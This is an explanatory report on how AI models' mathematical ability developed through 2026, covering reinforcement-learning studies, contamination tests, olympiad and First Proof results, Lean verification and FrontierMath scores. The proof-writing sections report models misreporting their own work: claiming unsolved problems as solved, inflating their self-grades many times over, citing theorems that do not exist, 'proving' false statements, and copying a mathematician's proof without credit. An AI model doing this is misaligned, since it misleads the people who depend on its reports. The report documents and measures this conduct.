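Hu and colleagues used 16 tests to compare 18 published models with the models they had been trained from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points in the others. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, while another gained about 30 points in its trained subjects and lost 23 in the others.

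In a controlled experiment, the same researchers trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in programming, and one in subjects such as law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on mathematics also improved at programming but got worse at the knowledge-based subjects. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, since mathematics and programming both follow definite steps while a legal question calls for interpretation. Training on the knowledge-based subjects improved performance in mathematics but, oddly, not in the knowledge-based subjects.

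The small model had already learned from R1's solutions, so it may have had little left to gain. When the researchers started from a different model, training on mathematics raised scores in the other subjects by an average of 1.4 points.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) came to a more optimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, and another by reinforcement learning from its own attempts at the same problems.

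| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

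Imitation and reinforcement learning improved mathematics by about the same amount, but only imitation worsened performance on programming, conversation and following instructions. The gains from reinforcement learning ranged from 43 points on AIME 2024 to less than 3 on medicine and less than 1 on following instructions.

A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, written for the machine-learning conference ICML, traces the difference to whose text the model learns from. Skills spread to other tasks when a model trained on its own outputs, whether by reinforcement learning or ordinary supervised training. A model that learns to copy another model's writing has to change much more, and Huan and colleagues found larger shifts in its internal representations. So imitation is harmful mainly when the text is unlike the model's own.

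The evidence that gains spread to other subjects is strongest for science. Aggarwal and colleagues trained four small models on problems in mathematics and physics, with another model checking the answers. The models gained 12% to 25% on the hardest GPQA questions and 7.5% to 17.5% on AIME 2024. GPQA includes physics, so some of the gain on it is in a subject the models had practised. According to *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, training on mathematics alone also improved performance in science and programming.

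Training on other tasks can also improve mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model practised only on logic puzzles, and the share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Puzzles and mathematics both involve searching, checking and backtracking. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used a model to reward answers to technical questions according to a list of criteria. Science scores rose by about 8 points, more than mathematics scores did. The trained model had started at about 25% on the science test, the score expected from guessing, so part of the gain may come from learning how to handle the questions at all. Still, the result suggests that mathematics doesn't automatically gain most when the reward comes from other tasks.

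The most useful attempt to reconcile these results is *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Whether reinforcement learning helps in other subjects therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the training data and the test. Only the improvement in mathematics was consistent, and that alone would help mathematics catch up with other subjects, whether or not models have a single general ability.

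### Does training add ability or only make it reliable?

Some researchers doubt that this training teaches models anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models with the training did better with one attempt, but on every mathematics test the versions without it caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without the training solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

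Training can raise a model's average score with one attempt per problem but reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the untrained model has a 5% chance on problem A and a 2% chance on problem B. Training raises the chance on A to 60% but lowers the chance on B to zero, because the model no longer uses the approach that B needs. With one attempt, the average score rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A.

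Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the untrained models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions already within their reach, and can narrow the range of problems they can solve.

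DeepSeek's view is similar. It credits pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics and code, with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The scoring formula supports this view, because the model learns nothing from a question it never solves.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their mathematics tests, but not on a planning puzzle that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved. Training raised the share of these puzzles solved with one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They also found that trained models used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24, but that 12.7% of the trained models' solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming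 problem, the untrained model compared every pair of items in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16.

This doesn't prove that the strategies were new, because a strategy missing from 16 attempts might appear in 1,000. In their own theory, Cheng and colleagues attribute both the gains and the losses to a shift in how often a model uses strategies it already has. If they are right, training made a rare but valid strategy for the puzzle common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts.

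The objection is therefore probably right about much of the training that researchers have been able to study, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. It matters less for the history of the mathematics lag than it may seem, because benchmarks and most users usually judge a model on one attempt. If the untrained models could already solve many of the problems occasionally, part of the lag was a lack of reliability, as the missing-verification explanation predicts. Yue and colleagues didn't test the models of 2020 to 2023, so nobody knows how much of the earlier lag was due to unreliability.

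### Could the models have seen the answers?

Contamination could also inflate the gains. If test answers leaked into the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could make a model better at recalling them, which would look like an improvement in reasoning. The leak could therefore raise the score after reinforcement learning more than the score before it, even though both versions of the model share the same pretraining.

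*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests whether a model has seen benchmark questions before by cutting them off. Given only the first 40% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 31% of 500 MATH problems and 14% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 69% and 18% when given the full questions. The shortened questions usually leave out what to find, so it's hard to see how the model could have answered them without having seen the originals. Many open experiments on reinforcement learning use Qwen models, so their scores on older tests are somewhat suspect.

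In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Qwen3 models could often answer MATH questions when given only the first 80% of the text, but almost never managed this on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Llama models scored near zero on truncated questions from every test, so the effect varies between model families.

AIME 2025 is therefore a fairer test of what training adds. Qwen3-14B-Base's score on it rose from 9.3% to 38.0% after reinforcement learning on mathematics, a gain of 29 points compared with 43 on AIME 2024. Contamination may explain some of the difference, but with only 30 problems a year, the two exams may simply differ in difficulty. Memorization can't plausibly account for most of the 29 points, since models from the same family showed almost no sign of having seen AIME 2025.

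## Written proofs, from the 2025 olympiads to open problems

By early 2025, the best models matched top human contestants on tests such as the AIME, which score only the final answer. In most advanced mathematics, the argument matters most, and when researchers began to grade whole proofs, they found that models were much worse at writing proofs than at finding answers. On competition problems, this gap closed within about a year.

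### The 2025 USA olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six problems over two days, and students qualify through earlier contests, including the AIME. Each problem asks for a full proof worth up to 7 points, so the maximum score is 42. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to eleven reasoning models, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times. The four markers had all been on their national olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection, and two of them marked each problem independently. The olympiad publishes no marking scheme, so the team wrote one that gave partial credit for real progress.

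| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 |

The top four models earned most of their points on problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Three of the four came out after the problems were public, so their scores may be slightly inflated. Only one of the other seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks. The o1-pro runs cost $228.

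o4-mini's 8 points are 19% of the maximum. Its reported score on the 2025 AIME was 99.5%, according to Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Much of that drop must come from difficulty, because the USAMO is the harder contest. The effect of the grading is easier to see in a single problem.

Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i things from n. Problem 5 asks which positive whole numbers k make

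(C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k) / (n + 1)

a whole number for every n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which comes to 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Odd values of k fail, and a solver who tries a few more cases will soon guess that every even k works. The guess is right, and final-answer grading would accept it. Proving it for every n is the hard part, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

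The markers noted the first error in each solution, and faulty logic was the most common kind. Claude 3.7, for instance, proved a fact in one case and then treated it as true in all cases. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models also tested a pattern on small numbers and then claimed it held in general, which can earn full marks when only the final answer is graded. Most models calculated well, so better arithmetic would have changed little.

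Some errors look like products of final-answer training, which teaches a model to put its answer in a box. On problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but then boxed only the number 2. In its failed attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that the markers could not find.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had, except in two attempts where o3 conceded that it had no rigorous solution. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 also inflated scores by a factor of up to 22 when they marked proofs, even though Petrov and colleagues had given them the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human markers gave them 0.9. These failures fit the missing-verification explanation, because in the spring of 2025 developers had no check for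 proofs as easy to run and reliable as the one they used for final answers.

### Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without the internet or other tools. Three former medallists marked its proofs.

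Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the model at OpenAI, said that they had used a general-purpose reasoning model. They said that they could now grade work with no single checkable answer during training, and that the model could think for hours instead of minutes. They did not explain how they graded proofs.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was weak evidence of new ability, because the exam was unusually lopsided. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rated the difficulty of the six problems at 5, 15, 15, 20, 25 and 50. The models solved the five problems rated 25 or lower and failed the one rated 50, which he classed as "brutal". A specialised Google system, AlphaProof, had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the exam could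 not show whether the new models had surpassed these earlier systems.

The models also worked differently from people on the problem people found easiest, which concerns lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can shrink the problem by noticing that one line must run along a side of the triangle. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition.

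The argument about difficulty is convincing, but the result is still a real achievement, as Epoch AI accepts. Each model had a single submission, and its five proofs contained no logical gaps. A few months earlier, most models had given confident but invalid proofs for nearly every problem on the USAMO. OpenAI's model also left the sixth problem unanswered rather than inventing a proof.

### Perfect scores in 2026

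A year later, olympiads could no longer distinguish between the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. On the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, official markers gave 86% to a DeepSeek model running inside a larger proof-writing program, a score that would have placed it among the top three participants.

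Automatic marking had improved as well. GPT-5.4's marks for three models' USAMO proofs were within one percentage point of the final marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less reliable and gave its own proofs 86%, compared with a final mark of 74%. The people who settled the final marks were reviewing automatic ones, which may have made the agreement closer.

Models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, then scored full marks at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 students also scored the full 42 points. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Those four scores deserve less weight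 because AI agents built on Claude marked the solutions, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

### First Proof

Unlike research problems, olympiad problems are designed to have neat solutions. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research, whose proofs they had not released, and gave anyone a week to solve them with AI. The first problems in this project, called First Proof, were lemmas, minor theorems used to prove a larger result, of the kind a mathematician might give a talented graduate student.

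Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that, in the organisers' own trials, public models wrote confident proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of the two. Contamination did not help the models solve the first problem. An archived copy of its author's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

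OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct, after experts found a mistake in another that the company had believed was correct. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and, for some problems, chose the best of several attempts, so the result does not show what the model could do alone.

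*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran every test themselves for the second batch, in June 2026.

1. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had solved in at most eight pages and never published.
2. The organisers tried the problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and these models solved none of the ten problems in the final set.
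3. Each competing system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help.
4. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, and two or three specialists refereed each solution.
5. The referees rated a solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection.

Only the ratings "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" counted as a pass. Referees considered an error minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. A correct proof could not fail for poor writing or missing citations, so the scores measure correctness alone. Because the problems had been tried on public models, they were probably harder for AI than a random sample of research lemmas.

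OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro competed with one prompt per problem. The other entrants were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, check its work and make it try again. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, can consult several companies' models when it gets stuck. It scored best, with six or seven correct solutions to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's four or five, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The counts are uncertain because some solutions were borderline between needing minor and major revisions.

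In the third batch, in October 2026, the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long, and the organisers introduced negative marks to give systems a reason to leave a problem unanswered. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 counting as correct. The table combines the cost figures from Abouzaid and colleagues and from First Proof (2026), the project's account of the third batch, with the individual scores from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

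| Batch | System | Correct out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Public models | 2 | not given |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | 6 or 7 | $3,186 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 4 or 5 | $117 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | 4 | not given |
| October 2026 | Siege, using Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | not given |
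| October 2026 | Humanize, an open-weight system | 0 | about $2,000 |

Each batch had only ten problems, all new, so a difference of one or two solutions means little, but the rise from two to nine in eight months is too large to be luck. Correct proofs also became cheap, at about $5 each for GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil, which is built on Astra, spent another $1,852 to get two more, or $926 each. The organisers worry that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research.

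The open-weight entrant used Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI that anyone can download. All its submissions contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025. Yet Kimi K3 is one of the four models that got full marks on the IMO in Das's test. Unless the AI markers were very lenient, a perfect olympiad score is weak evidence that a model can do research mathematics.

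### Borrowed arguments and poor explanations

Correct proofs in the second batch often failed to credit the work they relied on. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, proving how short a paper Möbius band can be relative to its width. He contributed a reformulated version of the problem so that a system could not simply quote his published theorem. Three of the four systems solved it by translating his proof into the new setting. One reused his terminology and his labels, B, T, D and H, without citing his paper. Another copied the labels and cited older work on the question but not his. The referees said a journal would probably have rejected such a paper at once.

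Attribution has improved but is still unreliable. In the third batch, reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

The systems' poor writing makes their proofs harder to check. Referees of the second batch repeatedly complained that the systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried past the difficult ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. Readers therefore get the least help where an error is most likely. Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was how hard the solutions are to check. In the third batch, a third of ProofCouncil's answers still received a negative average score for exposition.

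### Recognising a failed proof

MathArena's BrokenArXiv test checks whether models claim to prove false statements. The researchers altered results from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it has no proof.

| Model | 2026 USAMO | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
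| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 could write almost perfect olympiad proofs but still claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements. This may be partly because the prompt asks for a proof, which implies that one exists. The scores date from May 2026, and GPT-5.5's lead over its predecessor shows how fast this weakness can shrink.

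Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a related inconsistency with short proofs in a simple logical notation. Models often wrote a proof with a faulty step and then rejected the same step when they saw it in isolation.

Negative marks in First Proof's third batch gave systems a reason to be cautious. Siege declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. It may have been too cautious, since every problem was solved by at least one system, but a system that cannot solve a problem is still right to decline it.

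### From found papers to solved problems

Mathematicians have reason to be wary of claims that AI has solved open problems. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). In August 2026, OpenAI solved ten open problems with computer-checked proofs, which Bloom called "big news", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

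On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and the model proved that a solution can break down in finite time. The work took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalise and verify the result, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

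The same model produced the 722 manuscripts released on October 6, which cover 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The manuscripts include a resolution of the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a publication. That is not a success rate, because some results are partial and others may have been too minor to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to release the unsolved problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI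 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found these mistakes in an internal audit. The number of errors still to be found in the unchecked manuscripts is unknown.

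A company's own selection of problems and results cannot show how models do on an ordinary open question. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, instead drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers. They gave the conjectures to three OpenAI models in turn, with each model receiving only those still unresolved.

| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
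|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed an answer to 125 of the 200, typically for less than $2 per attempt. Jenne and colleagues had a fresh copy of the same model review each answer, and it accepted 84% of them, or about 105. No specialist checked them, so the number of correct answers could be lower.

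Many of the refutations were also less interesting than the word suggests. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the two GPT-5.6 models were ones that a specialist would try first. Some relied on careless wording in the conjecture, using trivial cases such as a graph with a single point or a group with a single element, which its authors had probably meant to exclude. GPT-6 Astra Pro was given the conjectures that had survived the other two models, and its counterexamples usually took more ingenuity.

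### What a Lean check guarantees

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement at the top of the file follows from the axioms of mathematics. A proof is complete only if it adds no axioms of its own and does not use the command "sorry", which lets an author skip a step. Lean's check gives a stronger guarantee than refereeing usually does, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem. Lean also does not check the paper that accompanies the code.

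Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate the difference with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem that p(x) is never negative for x ≥ −1 is true, because

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. At x = 0 the faulty formula gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it, confirming the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

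The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code is subtler in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. One step of the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function, which measure how sharply it varies, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean code needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker statement. The paper's version looks sound, since it sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid, and such a sum is finite for any power greater than 2. The Lean code uses a power of 4 and never checks the paper's argument. In another step, which bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure, Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the method of proof.

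None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results, which the Lean check may not have verified.

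Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result does not show how often translations go wrong in practice, and a person can compare a particular paper with its code, as the team did.

Until recently, models were weak at writing Lean code. In May 2026, the best model in MathArena's tests, working on a modest budget, could prove only 17% of a set of recent research results in Lean. By October, OpenAI had Lean proofs for about two-fifths of its main results, though it used an unreleased model and far more computing power.

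Some results are even harder to assess. On October 26, OpenAI said that its model had settled part of another million-dollar problem by proving that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

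## FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems whose final answers a short program can check, which avoids the expense of marking proofs. In November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. By September 2026, the best models solved nearly all of them. The models had become far better at mathematics, but Epoch AI had also changed the test after finding errors in two-fifths of its problems.

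### How Epoch AI designed the problems

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), including professors, olympiad question writers and Fields medalists. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that its solution could not have been in a model's training data. Each answer had to be a large number or a more complicated object, such as a matrix or a formula, with less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem before it joined the benchmark.

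A model can reason at length and run Python programs, and it submits its answer as a short piece of Python code. A script checks the result and awards one point or none. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may read and write up to a million tokens per problem, but must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) points out that the scores therefore measure how well models do mathematics with computing tools. Since a model can use Python for long multiplications, the way numbers are split into tokens can explain little of the low 2% score.

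The problems fall into four tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 early research. These three tiers originally had 300 problems. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, which has 50 exceptionally difficult problems. It has published only 12 problems, as examples, and almost all reported scores are for the private ones.

GPT-4o and o1-preview were among the models that scored under 2% on FrontierMath in 2024, when top models scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH. Scientific American went too far in taking the 2% as a sign that these models could not reason, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days, and most people who can reason would score zero.

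The answers are hard to guess, so a model is less likely to get one right without a valid argument, though it still can. Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 of the full reasoning records of OpenAI's o3-mini to see how it reached its answers. They found that its knowledge of mathematics was extremely wide and went beyond memorisation.

### OpenAI's money and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company commissioned 300 problems and has access to all of them and to the solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI can test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

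Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal who was funding the benchmark, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who the funder was. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after a contractor complained publicly.

This arrangement matters because OpenAI can read most of the answers to a test that Epoch AI built to resist memorisation. The available results suggest that OpenAI gained little from them. On Tier 4, it has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). Training on the 28 problems would have produced the opposite pattern, unless the held-back ones were much easier. Anthropic,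 which has no such access, later held the record on all four tiers.

### The best scores by date

The table separates the two versions of the test. The second dates from June 2026, when Epoch AI released its corrections.

| Date | Version | Best on Tiers 1 to 3 | Best on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | first | under 2% | not yet created |
| Early 2025 | first | 11% (o3-mini) | not yet created |
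| Mid-2025 | first | 19% (o4-mini) | none given |
| Autumn 2025 | first | none given | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| End of 2025 | first | 40.7% | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| January 2026 | first | none given | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| June 2026 | second | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | 88% (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | second | 94% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Epoch AI measured the scores up to June 2026. It reports the 40.7% for the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports the June 2026 results. The September score on Tier 4 comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. The 94% comes from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and presumably refers to Tiers 1 to 3, since the record on Tier 4 was already higher.

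The largest jump in the table, between the winter and June 2026, coincides with the change of version, so part of the increase may come from the corrected test rather than from better models.

### One model, several scores

Scores also depended on how the tester ran the model. Epoch AI measured 11% for o3-mini, while OpenAI's figure was about three times as high. Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI didn't know why OpenAI's figure was higher. He suggested some combination of a very large amount of computing power, tools, the software used to run the model and a majority vote over several attempts.

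Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also suggests that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch AI's test. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each of these factors contributed. Taking a vote among many attempts or selecting one of them could plausibly account for a good deal of the difference in scores, since both methods raised o1's score on the AIME.

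The two scores for o3 show a similar discrepancy, but both the set-up and the model differed. OpenAI announced a score of just over 25% in December 2024, and Epoch AI measured about 10% the following April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark, reported that OpenAI had confirmed that the o3 it released in April was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December.

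In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It reran some recent, strong models under the new limit but not all the older ones, so part of the increase in scores in late 2025 may come from the higher limit.

Technical failures lowered some scores. When connections to Google's service kept failing, Epoch AI retried each problem at least ten times before counting it as wrong. In one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, this happened on 21 of 290 problems (7%), and the model scored 10%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4 with three such failures among 48 problems, which could have lowered its score by up to six points.

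Scores also vary by chance, particularly on a small set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ChatGPT website and one through Epoch AI's usual program. The model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives eight, which raises the score from 13% to 17% without any change in the model.

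### Errors in two-fifths of the problems

When Epoch AI launched the test, reviewers rechecked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one had rejected correct answers, and five entries, all versions of GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2, gained a point after regrading. The other problem had an error in the question, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10%. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.

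In one of the published examples, several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed. The grader rejected their answers because the printed problem wasn't the one its author had intended.

A much larger review followed. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would go through them. In the corrected version, released on June 12, Epoch AI had fixed 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and fixed 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, more than eight times the rate in the first estimate. Expert reviewers had missed most of these errors in 2024. Perhaps only models strong enough to solve the problems could find the errors quickly.

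After the corrections, scores rose and the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. A simple calculation shows why both should happen. Let e be the share of problems that are so faulty that no solver can get the point, and t the share of sound problems that a model solves. Its score is then

s = (1 − e) × t.

With a third of the problems faulty, a model that solves 90% of the sound ones scores 60%, and one that solves 75% scores 50%. The errors reduce every score by a third, which narrows the differences between models but doesn't change their order.

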